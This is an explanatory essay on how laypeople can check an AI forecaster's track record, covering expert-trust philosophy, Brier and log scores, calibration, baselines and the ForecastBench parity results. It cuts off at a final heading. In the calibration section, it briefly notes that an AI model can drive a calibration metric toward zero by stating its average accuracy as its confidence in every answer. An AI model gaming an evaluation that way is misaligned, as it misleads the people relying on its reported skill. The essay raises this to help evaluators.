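# How non-experts can check a superhuman forecaster's track record before trusting it

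## Judging a forecaster who knows more than you do

A forecaster is any person, group, market or AI system that states probabilities for events, and its track record is the full set of its past forecasts and their outcomes. Companies now sell AI forecasters to the public. Most are a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through lengthy research. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked one from the company FutureSearch how likely it is that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes, with 212 sources attached, at a cost of $8.

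The best AI systems of 2026 are roughly level with superforecasters, people who stood out for accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In the newest head-to-head contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), a gap that could easily be due to chance.

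Suppose a city's shelter office must decide in September whether to lease a second building for the winter, and a vendor offers it an AI forecaster. The system puts the chance that demand will exceed the existing beds at 30% and gives several pages of reasons. The staff can read the reasons but can't tell whether a good forecaster would have weighed them that way, so they have to judge the forecaster without relying on its reasoning.

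### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem, and most recent work on it starts from Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001). Goldman's novice has no opinions in the field, or isn't confident enough to use them, and can't become an expert before having to decide. John Hardwig had concluded that such a person's trust must be blind. Goldman disagrees, arguing that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think the expert has good ones. He lists five sources of evidence a novice can use to judge this.

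- the arguments that rival experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who judge experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Arguments help a novice less than one would hope. The novice usually can't check the premises, and can only watch whether one side keeps answering objections while the other runs out of replies. Goldman counts this as a sign of expertise, but a delicate one, because coaching can produce the same smoothness. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. The sign is even weaker for an AI forecaster, because a language model can write fluent reasons for almost any number. Lange (2025) also points out in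 *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI systems show none of the hesitation or self-doubt that can reveal when a human is unsure.

Agreement looks more solid, and Goldman takes some trouble to show when it is empty. Say the novice knows that expert X believes a hypothesis H, and then learns that expert Y believes it too. By Bayes' rule, Y's opinion adds weight only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

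A second person's agreement with a forecaster is evidence only if that person might have caught the forecaster's mistake. A guru's blind follower adds nothing, because he is certain to agree whether the guru is right or wrong. Someone who copies the guru 80% of the time, regardless of whether the guru is right, adds nothing either. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander checked the forecast about colds against Preseen's AI forecaster, which gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, who gave 5–10%. That is mildly reassuring, but two AI systems that rest on similar general models and read the same websites could easily share an error, and a customer can't see how independent they are. Credentials have the same weakness, since on Goldman's account they amount to agreement with whoever issues them.

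Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. But someone with no opinions in a field needs a way to tell whether an expert's past answers were right. Goldman's solution is that a layperson who can't check a statement at one date may be able to check it later. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether it will happen, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If someone keeps making such claims and keeps being right, the novice can infer that this person has some way of knowing that other people lack, without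 ever learning what it is.

Forecasts fit this pattern well, since most can be checked by waiting. But luck is harder to rule out, because most forecasting questions have only two answers, yes and no, and a guesser will get plenty of them right. Goldman's argument against luck relies on questions with huge numbers of possible answers. A doctor who picks the one medicine that works out of tens of thousands, for example, probably didn't guess.

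Levy doubts that novices can use any of the five criteria to decide whom to trust without the expertise they lack. To judge whether the experts in a field agree for good reasons, for example, a novice has to know in detail who properly relies on whom. The objection seems strong against judging experts by their arguments or agreement, but rather weak against track records of predictions that anyone can check, such as eclipses. The shelter staff can read a bed count in March without any forecasting skill. To tell whether a set of past forecasts amounts to evidence, they mostly need arithmetic and bookkeeping, which are much easier to acquire.

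### An expert with something to sell

Goldman's astronomer has no reason to mislead anyone about eclipses, but the vendor wants a contract. In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero calls situations like the vendor's "strategic expertise contexts". They meet four conditions: one party knows much less than the other, and both know it; the gap comes from expertise; their interests diverge to some degree; and the divergence gives the novice at least some reason not to trust the expert completely. Patients, legal clients, voters and car owners are often in this position.

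The novice has up to four things to find out: whether the source is an expert at all, whether it is more expert than the alternative, whether it is sincere, and whether a particular statement is likely to be true. With an AI forecaster, the worry about sincerity is largely about the vendor, who decides which results to publish. A record of right answers mainly helps the novice judge expertise, so Guerrero also wants a record of integrity, which would show whether the expert has cherry-picked data, held back unfavorable results, or claimed authority outside the field.

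Both records are hard to get. Often they don't exist, aren't public, or come from the experts' own efforts to manage their image. Guerrero proposes that a neutral body keep a database of experts with both records on file, and says an expert's refusal to appear in it would itself be grounds for suspicion. He also discusses arrangements that make experts suffer if they are wrong. In one story, the Chinese airline officials responsible for protecting their company's computers from the millennium bug were on a plane as the year 2000 began. Such arrangements need an outcome that outsiders can observe, and a badly chosen target can encourage cheating, as when executives whose pay depends on the share price commit fraud to raise it.

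The argument over AI forecasters already looks like one of Guerrero's cases. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the Forecasting Research Institute's finding of parity because the institute compared AI systems from 2026 with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells the work of human superforecasters, so it has an obvious interest in the answer. But the objection is fair, and the institute lists the same limitation among its own caveats. Knowing about Good Judgment's interest doesn't settle much here, so someone still has to look at the numbers.

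### What "superhuman" adds

As long as AI forecasters are about as good as the best human forecasters, the shelter office can ask a few of those people for a second opinion. That may not last, because if the trend in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* continues, AI forecasters should be well ahead of the best people by mid-2027.

Human agreement then no longer confirms much. If the AI forecaster's numbers always matched those of good human forecasters, the office would save time and money (a human team can take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars) but gain no accuracy. Any extra accuracy from a superhuman forecaster must come from the cases where it disagrees with the human experts. A broken forecaster also disagrees with them, so the experts' disapproval is equally consistent with either, and the office can't use it to tell which one it has.

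Outcomes can show whether an AI forecaster is better than human experts. Suppose the experts give each of 100 events a 10% chance and the AI gives each a 40% chance. If about 10 of the events happen, the experts were right, and if about 40 happen, the AI was. Asking more humans before the outcomes are known would only produce more estimates of 10%. Comparison with human opinion can still catch gross faults, such as a forecast that the sun has a 50% chance of rising tomorrow, but it can't show that a forecaster is better than the people making the comparison.

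Lange argues that people should withhold or revisit their deference to an AI authority when, among other things, a comparably reliable authority disagrees with it. This common safeguard is weaker when the forecaster is superhuman, because no human is comparably reliable and only a conflicting forecast from another machine can meet the condition.

In practice, people will be tempted to drop the forecaster as soon as it contradicts them. Alexander admits he did this. He asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers, a cause to which his own movement has committed money and energy. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He decided that such systems aren't good at this kind of question. He may be right, since AI experts have in the past beaten superforecasters at predicting AI. But a user who accepts only the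 forecasts he already agrees with gets nothing from the forecaster, however good it is.

Another problem arises if everyone follows the same leader. Huang, in *Track Records*, simulated a community of scientists who estimate a coin's bias from their own tosses. Some process the evidence more noisily than others, and everyone can see everyone's complete and correct record of predictions. In one version, the scientists rank each other by those records but form their beliefs alone. In the other, they also shift their beliefs toward those of the top-ranked scientists. The second community ended up less accurate and worse at recognizing its real experts, because it converged too early on the opinions of a few. The model is very simple, and an outsider in it could still score one forecaster against outcomes, but it suggests that records will become less useful for telling forecasters apart as more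 of them copy the leading AI system.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that an AI system could build a strong forecasting record, and that people might then trust it on controversial subjects where nobody can easily verify the answers. Whether skill carries over like that is an open question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that in a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party winning the election would change the chance of a market crash, than on ordinary ones.

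### The vocabulary, and why one forecast proves so little

To check forecasts against outcomes, the shelter office has to know exactly what each forecast claims. A *probability forecast* gives the chance of an event as a number, here 30%, instead of a yes or no. The *question* specifies the event, here whether the city's nightly count will exceed 1,200 people on any night from December 1 through February 28. *Resolution* means settling the question by a rule everyone fixed beforehand, such as reading the city's published counts on March 1. Loose wording makes a question hard to resolve. For example, halving the number of colds is a different event from halving the number of people who catch one in a given year. The *horizon* is the time between the forecast and the date the question resolves, about five and a half months for a shelter forecast made in mid-September and fourteen years for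 the forecast about colds.

The *base rate* is how often that kind of event happens. If the count went over 1,200 in three of the last ten winters, the base rate is 30%, and the office could have worked out the vendor's number itself.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match the frequencies of events. A forecaster who gives 30% to 200 events is well calibrated at that level if about 60 of them happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Suppose one forecaster gives 30% before each of those ten winters, while another gives 60% before five of them, including all three bad ones, and 0% before the other five. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second would have helped anyone decide when to lease a building.

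If the count reaches 1,240 on January 20, that does not show that the 30% forecast was wrong, because things with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. If a rival forecaster had given 60%, the outcome would favor the rival, but only by a factor of two (60 against 30). If the count had stayed below 1,200 all winter, the evidence would have favored the first forecaster by a factor of 1.75 (70 against 40). Either result is weak evidence. A single question can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

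The office also can't rely on a claim that the system "gets 85% of questions right." It isn't clear what it would mean for a forecast of 30% to be right. Any such figure also depends entirely on how hard the questions were, as Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so even a perfect score would not show skill if the questions were as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

So the staff need many forecasts, and they need to put some questions to the whole record before they lean on it:

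1. Does the scoring give the best expected score to a forecaster who states its true belief?
2. How would a simple rule, a market price or a group of good human forecasters have scored on the same questions?
3. Are there enough forecasts to rule out luck?
4. Could a forecaster with no knowledge have passed the same test?
5. Does the record contain every forecast, or only the ones that somebody chose to show?
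6. Did the forecasts come before the events, or did the system "forecast" things that had already happened, with a chance that the answers leaked in?
7. Who kept the record, and could the vendor have altered it?
8. What can stand in for outcomes when a question resolves in 2040, or never?
9. Have forecasters with records this good gone wrong before, and how?
10. How much of the decision about the building should rest on a record that holds up?

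## How forecasts are scored

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and its outcome into a number, and a forecaster's score is the average of those numbers over the whole record. The usual rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

If the vendor's system gives a 30% chance that the shelter count will go over 1,200 this winter and it never does, the forecast scores 0.3² = 0.09. If the count does go over, the forecast scores 0.7² = 0.49. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25.

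The name comes from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would earn a good grade than to work out the weather. He wanted a rule that gave them no reason to do so. (His original version adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, and its scores need halving to match modern ones.)

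The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces to a 1952 paper by Good. It looks only at the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

The log score for the 30% forecast is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the count stays under 1,200 and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it goes over. Lower is again better, though some papers drop the minus sign, so that higher is better. The log score has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which makes the average over the whole record infinite too.

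### Why honesty pays

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports r. With probability p the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − r)². Otherwise it is r². So the forecaster expects

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
= r² − 2pr + p
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The other term is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 30% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 30%, and a worse score of 0.25 if they report 10%.

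The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain gap between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% but only 0.30 for reporting 0%, so exaggerating would lower the expected penalty. The log score also favors honest reports. A forecaster who believes p and reports r expects a penalty of −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and setting the derivative with respect to r to zero shows that this is lowest when r = p.

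Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if reporting your true belief gives an expected score at least as good as any other report, and *strictly proper* if it gives a better one than every other report. "Percent correct" counts a forecast as right if it was above 50% and the event happened, or below 50% and it didn't. A forecaster who believes 30% expects to be right 70% of the time by saying 30%, but also by saying 49% or 0%. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) therefore class percent correct as proper but not strictly proper in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*. This is a problem for the shelter office, which needs the stated number to reflect the forecaster's belief, because the rule doesn't reward the forecaster for reporting 30% over any other number below 50%.

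A forecaster can get a high percentage correct without any skill, as meteorologists learned in 1884. That year, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, 96.6% of them correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Yet Finley's forecasts did show some skill. According to the counts in Murphy (1996), *The Finley Affair*, tornadoes followed 28 of his 100 tornado warnings and only 23 of his 2,703 forecasts of no tornado. If he had stated those frequencies as probabilities, 28% and 0.85%, his Brier score would have been 0.0153 (lower is better), against 0.0179 for someone who gave the overall rate of 1.8% every time. Percent correct would rate those two forecasters equally, because neither ever gives a tornado more than a 50% chance and so all their forecasts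 would count as "no tornado".

### Taking a score apart

Forecaster A gives each of 100 events a 30% chance, and 30 of them happen. The squared error is 0.49 for each event that happens and 0.09 for each of the other 70. These add up to 21, so the Brier score, which is the average, is 0.21.

Forecaster B says 80% on 30 of the questions, and 24 of those events happen. On the other 70 B says 10%, and 6 happen. The first group costs 24 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.64 = 4.8 and the second costs 6 × 0.81 + 64 × 0.01 = 5.5. The total is 10.3 and the Brier score is 0.103, about half of A's. (The log scores are 0.61 for A and 0.36 for B.)

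A and B are both well calibrated. Events that A gave a 30% chance happened 30% of the time. Those that B gave 80% happened 80% of the time, and those that B gave 10% happened 8.6% of the time. A third forecaster, C, helps show where B's advantage comes from. C sorts the questions exactly as B does but says 100% and 0% instead of 80% and 10%. C is wrong 12 times, with a penalty of 1 each time, and scores 0.12.

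In 1973 Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of Finley's forecasts, showed that any Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easy way to get them, which is to score two more sets of forecasts against the same outcomes. The first set replaces each stated probability with how often the events given that probability happened, so C's 100% becomes 80% and its 0% becomes 8.6%. Corrected this way, C scores 0.103. The second set gives every event the base rate, 30%, and scores 0.21.

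Miscalibration is how much C's score worsens because it stated the wrong probabilities, 0.120 − 0.103 = 0.017. Discrimination is how much the corrected forecasts improve on the base rate's score, 0.210 − 0.103 = 0.107. Uncertainty is the base rate's score, 0.210. It equals base rate × (1 − base rate), so it is the same for everyone who answers those questions.

| Forecaster | Says | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
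| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% on all 100 | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| B | 80% on 30, 10% on 70 | 0.103 | 0.0001 | 0.107 | 0.210 |
| C | 100% on 30, 0% on 70 | 0.120 | 0.017 | 0.107 | 0.210 |

C is overconfident but still far more useful than A. A customer who has seen C's record can read "100%" as 80% and get almost exactly B's forecasts. Nobody can correct A's forecasts this way, because A never separated the likely events from the unlikely ones.

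Real forecasters differ in the same way. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the Brier scores of several agencies that forecast solar flares a day ahead into components, including miscalibration and discrimination. The US and Korean agencies were almost equally well calibrated, with miscalibration of 0.006 and 0.007. But the US agency had a much better Brier score (0.144 against 0.184) because its discrimination was about twice as high (0.073 against 0.035).

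The uncertainty term is also why a Brier score means little without a base rate. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave four Claude models questions from the betting site Polymarket and did not let them search for information. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, the models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, but always giving the base rate would have scored about 0.216, which is much closer to the models' scores. These are older models answering from memory, so the figures are no guide to the systems now on sale. The mix of topics affected scores more than the choice of model. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports, while the four models' overall scores were within 0.01 of each other. A vendor could therefore improve its average considerably just by answering more weather questions.

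### When the better forecaster looks worse

Companies often advertise calibration alone, but it is a poor way to rank forecasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question about whether each will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance. Exactly one in 100 is elected, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help identify the winner. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. Its 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time, and its 0.5% forecasts never do. The second forecaster is more useful, even though its calibration is worse.

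The example slightly understates how well calibration works, because with one pope and five front-runners the observed rate can only be 0% or 20%, never the forecast 10%. Over many conclaves in which a front-runner won half the time, the discerning forecaster would look well calibrated. But real records contain many small groups like this. Proper scores rank the two forecasters correctly even on a single conclave. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.0099 for the uniform forecaster and 0.0085 for the discerning one. The log score, also better when lower, is 0.056 for the uniform forecaster and 0.032 for the discerning one.

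A forecaster can also be well calibrated without skill, like the one who gave 30% before every winter. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that an AI model can push the most common measure of calibration error toward zero by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Some methods achieve calibration without any knowledge of the subject.

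### Toss-ups and rare events

Brier scores are also hard to compare across events with different base rates. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for a toss-up but only 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. That leaves much less room to improve on the rare event, however hard it is to predict.

Paleka and colleagues work through an example with 50 toss-ups and 50 events that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the toss-ups has an average Brier score of about 0.125, where lower is better. A second forecaster, who gives every rare event a 5% chance but lowers the toss-up score from 0.25 to 0.15, does better, with an average of about 0.10. If the toss-ups are football matches and the rare events are bank failures, most users would prefer the first forecaster. The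 log score also favors the second forecaster, but by less. If the second forecaster reaches 0.15 on the toss-ups with well-calibrated forecasts of 82% and 18%, the average log scores are about 0.35 for the first forecaster and 0.34 for the second.

The Brier and log scores treat differences between very small probabilities very differently. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.9998, while their log scores are 4.6 and 9.2. Now suppose they give the same forecasts on 1,000 questions where the true chance is 1%, so that about ten of the events happen. The second forecaster has understated the risk a hundredfold, but on average this adds only about 0.1 to its total Brier penalty, less than the 0.25 penalty for a single forecast of 50%. It adds about 36 to its total log penalty. An office that wants to know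 about rare events such as floods or bank runs should therefore ask for the log score.

The log score can also be too harsh. In the solar flare comparison, the Korean agency beat Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193, but its log score was infinite. A single forecast of 0% or 100% that turns out wrong is enough to cause this. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, thought it unacceptable to treat such a forecast as "an unforgivable sin." Many people avoid the problem by clipping forecasts, for example by raising any forecast below 0.1% to 0.1% before scoring it. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) do this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, capping the log penalty at 6.9. Clipping also means that nobody can tell from the score whether the forecaster said 0.1% or 0.0001%.

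Turtel and colleagues also found that the choice of scoring rule can affect the forecaster itself. They trained copies of one AI model on the same questions, each with a different strictly proper rule as its reward. The copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the copy trained on the log score had the best log score and the best calibration. The differences in accuracy were tiny (Brier scores of 0.1648 and 0.1653), so this is no reason to prefer one vendor to another. But a vendor will want to report the score it trained on, so it is worth asking for both.

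The user's own decision can help settle which rule matters. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that every proper rule is a weighted average of the losses of people who act at different probability thresholds. The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight, the log score puts far more weight near 0% and 100%, and percent correct considers only people who act at exactly 50%. If the second building costs $50,000 and running out of beds without it would cost the city $250,000, the office should lease whenever the chance of a shortage is above 20%. It can score past forecasts by that standard, counting 1 penalty point for each needless lease and 4 for each shortage that a lease would have prevented. Skill at telling 60% from 80% doesn't improve a forecaster's score on this test, because the office would lease either way.

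### When the answer key is wrong

The proof that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting honestly assumes that someone records the outcomes correctly. Paleka and colleagues mention repeated mistaken or controversial resolutions on Polymarket. They also mention an earlier project in which an AI system with web search resolved the questions, with an error rate of 1–5%.

Suppose each yes-or-no outcome has a 2% chance of being recorded incorrectly. An event with a true chance of 0.1% then has about a 2.1% chance of being recorded as a yes, nearly always by mistake. The scoring rule is still proper, but it rewards the best forecast of what the records will show rather than of what will happen, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by saying 2.1%. Over many such questions, a forecaster who says the true 0.1% expects an average log score of 0.146, where lower is better, while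 one who says 2.1% expects 0.102. On a set of very unlikely events, the log score can therefore measure recording errors more than the forecaster's skill.

The damage from wrongly recorded outcomes depends heavily on the questions. Suppose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and a share η of the outcomes is recorded wrongly. Paleka and colleagues prove that a forecaster who clips extreme forecasts then gets the best log score by raising every forecast below 2η/(1 + 2η) to that level and lowering every forecast above 1/(1 + 2η) to that level. With 5% errors, this means never going below 9% or above 91%. But clipping improves the score by less than 1%, because few of those questions have extreme probabilities. Errors hurt the Brier score less, because one wrong outcome can worsen a question's score by at most 1.

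### Reading a calibration chart

A calibration chart, also called a reliability diagram, has the stated probability along the bottom and the share of events that happened up the side. Each point usually represents a bin of forecasts, such as those between 60% and 70%. A point on the diagonal means that events happened as often as the forecaster said they would, and a point below it means they happened less often. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on optimistic pundits who gave 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time. Their point would be at 65% across and 15% up, far enough below the diagonal for a reader to see the problem without knowing statistics.

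Forecaster A's chart is a single point exactly on the diagonal, which looks better than B's. This is why Brier also wanted to know how many forecasts fall in each category. If nearly all of them are close to the base rate, good calibration is easy and not worth much. The counts also show which points to take seriously. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 80% five times, there is only a 41% chance that exactly four of the events happen. Otherwise, the point will be at least 20 percentage points off the diagonal. Some charts include a shaded band to allow for this chance variation. Dimitriadis and colleagues draw one that covers 90% of the curves a calibrated forecaster would produce, so only points outside it suggest a real fault.

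The choice of bins can completely hide a forecaster's errors. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to 20 events, of which 8 happen, and 70% to another 20, of which 18 happen. Both forecasts are off by 20 percentage points. But if one bin covers both groups, the average forecast is 65% and 26 of the 40 events happened, which is also 65%, so the point lands exactly on the diagonal. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm that sets the bins from the data, so the person drawing the chart doesn't choose them.

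To check any of this, the shelter office needs more than a chart and an average. The vendor should publish:

- the full list of questions with their exact wording, the probability given to each, and the outcome
- the base rate, both overall and for each type of question
- the number of questions in each bin
- who resolved the questions and how, and what share of the resolutions a second person checked
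- whether anyone clipped the forecasts before scoring them, and at what level

The base rate for each type of question matters because a forecaster can show discrimination just by knowing which type a question belongs to. In the mixture of toss-ups and 5% events, giving 27.5% to everything scores 0.199, while giving 50% to the toss-ups and 5% to the rest scores 0.149. The list of questions matters most, since anyone with a spreadsheet can use it to work out the scores, base rates and bins. The office can also score the forecaster on only the questions that resemble its own, perhaps forty about demand for city services among several thousand about elections and share prices.

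## What a score is compared with

A Brier score of 0.08 would be poor on events with a 5% chance and remarkably good on toss-ups, so the shelter office can't learn much from a vendor that reports only that average. The office needs to compare it with the score of a *baseline* on the same questions. The baseline can be a simple rule, a market price or a group of people.

A *skill score* turns the comparison into a fraction:

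skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who only matches the baseline, and negative for one who does worse. The choice of baseline can change the score greatly. Finley's tornado forecasts, restated as probabilities, have a skill score of 94% against someone who always says 50%, but giving the overall tornado rate of 1.8% every time scores 93% against that baseline. Against the overall rate, Finley's skill score is 14%.

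### Baselines from easy to hard

The easiest baseline to beat is a forecast of 50% on every question, which scores 0.25. Researchers mostly use it to mark the bottom of the scale. In autumn 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger calculated in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were 68% of the way from 0.25 to a perfect 0, and that GPT-4.5, the best AI model in their sample, was 60% of the way.

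The base rate is harder to beat. In a bot tournament that the forecasting site Metaculus ran in early 2026, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved no, so giving every question a 33% chance of yes would have scored about 0.22.

A simple trend can be even harder to beat than the base rate. The shelter office's base rate of 30% came from three bad winters in ten. Suppose those were the three most recent, because the count has been climbing steadily. Anyone could extend that trend on graph paper and put the chance well above 30%. A forecast of 85% would then look much less impressive compared with the trend than with the base rate. For quantities that mostly stay the same, the equivalent rule is to predict "no change".

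The next comparison is with the crowd forecast, usually the median of many people's forecasts, in which individual errors partly cancel. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the site's crowd forecast has ranked among its ten best forecasters over every two-year period since 2016. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, which found that events happened about as often as the crowds expected, though the forecasts had systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

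A market price is a crowd forecast from people who lose money when they are wrong. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 36 cents, the implied chance is roughly 36%. Anyone can look up the price before the event, which makes it a convenient baseline but also makes it easy for a forecaster to copy.

Superforecasters are usually the hardest baseline, but it matters whether the number comes from one of them or from several. As a reader pointed out to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median of a group is typically more accurate than any particular member, so setting one AI model against a superforecaster median is a little unfair to the model. (Many of the leading AI systems now combine several models, which evens things up.)

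The shelter office will rarely find a prediction market or a panel of superforecasters that covers its own beds. It can calculate base rates and trends in a spreadsheet, though, and a forecaster that can't beat those on questions about city services isn't worth paying for.

### When forecasters answer different questions

A skill score requires the forecaster and the benchmark to have answered the same questions. New AI systems arrive every few weeks, and nobody can afford to hire superforecasters for each one, so the people who run comparisons have had to find other ways to compare the two.

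Metaculus scores forecasters against each other. On a yes-or-no question, its head-to-head score is

100 × ln(A's probability ÷ B's probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. If A says 70%, B says 60% and the event happens, A gets 15 points. If it doesn't happen, A loses 29. A *peer score* is the average of such comparisons with every other participant, so 0 means average. This allows for hard questions, because everyone does badly on them. But the score depends on the company. If a hundred weak bots join the tournament, everyone else's peer score goes up without anyone forecasting better.

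The Forecasting Research Institute uses a *difficulty-adjusted score* on ForecastBench, its public test of AI forecasters. Every two weeks, ForecastBench releases 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from public data series, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given month than its recent average, or whether a swimmer will still hold a world record on a given date. The other half are "market questions", which come from Metaculus and three other forecasting platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The leaderboard gives the two halves equal weight.

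For a market question, ForecastBench adjusts a forecaster's Brier score by subtracting the market price's Brier score, so an adjusted score of −0.02 means that the forecaster beat the market by 0.02.

Dataset questions have no market price to subtract, so a statistical model treats each score as the sum of how hard the question was and how weak the forecaster is, and estimates both from all the scores at once. This allows two forecasters to be compared through a third who answered questions in common with each. Suppose superforecasters beat an old AI model by 0.03 on questions they shared in 2024, and a new system beats the same old model by 0.04 on questions from 2026. The adjustment then puts the new system 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters, although the two never answered the same question.

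The chain of comparisons is valid only if the old model forecasts as well in 2026 as it did in 2024. It may get worse as its knowledge of the world goes out of date, which would make any forecaster compared with it look better than it is. ForecastBench reduces this problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*).

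### The parity finding of July 2026

ForecastBench publishes its results as a "Brier Index". Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A higher score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 100%, and one who gives every question a 50% probability scores 50%. The score is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. In March 2026, superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best AI systems scored 67.9%.

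By July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top one, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it, since a real gap can easily go undetected in a short record. On market questions alone, Cassi ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI system had done before.

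The institute cautioned that the statistical link to the 2024 human forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and that rankings may change as more questions resolve. It also said the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the results fit parity between AI and humans better than an AI win.

Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, thinks the caveats are serious enough to undermine the headline result, and it objects to more than the age of the human forecasts. According to its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the superforecasters worked separately and under time pressure, with about eight forecasts per question, while even a basic paid job gets at least 16 people who discuss and update their forecasts. AI developers have also had two years to study the templates for the dataset questions, and they get many attempts. One respondent to a survey discussed in Good Judgment's *What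 Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warned that with enough evaluations, some system would eventually pass the human score by chance.

The age of the forecasts seems less damaging than Good Judgment suggests, because answers given in 2024 to questions from 2024 are still valid for comparison. The weak point is the series of comparisons used to connect them to 2026. The complaint about teamwork is a good objection to the word "superhuman", since a system can beat eight hurried people working alone without beating the best that humans can do. That complaint matters less to an office choosing between an $8 forecast and no forecast.

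Early results deserve particular caution. On ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, but three of them had fallen below by mid-April. In July, seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters.

Testing a new group of superforecasters on current questions would settle much of this. The institute planned to do this in fall 2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December.

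### Copying the market

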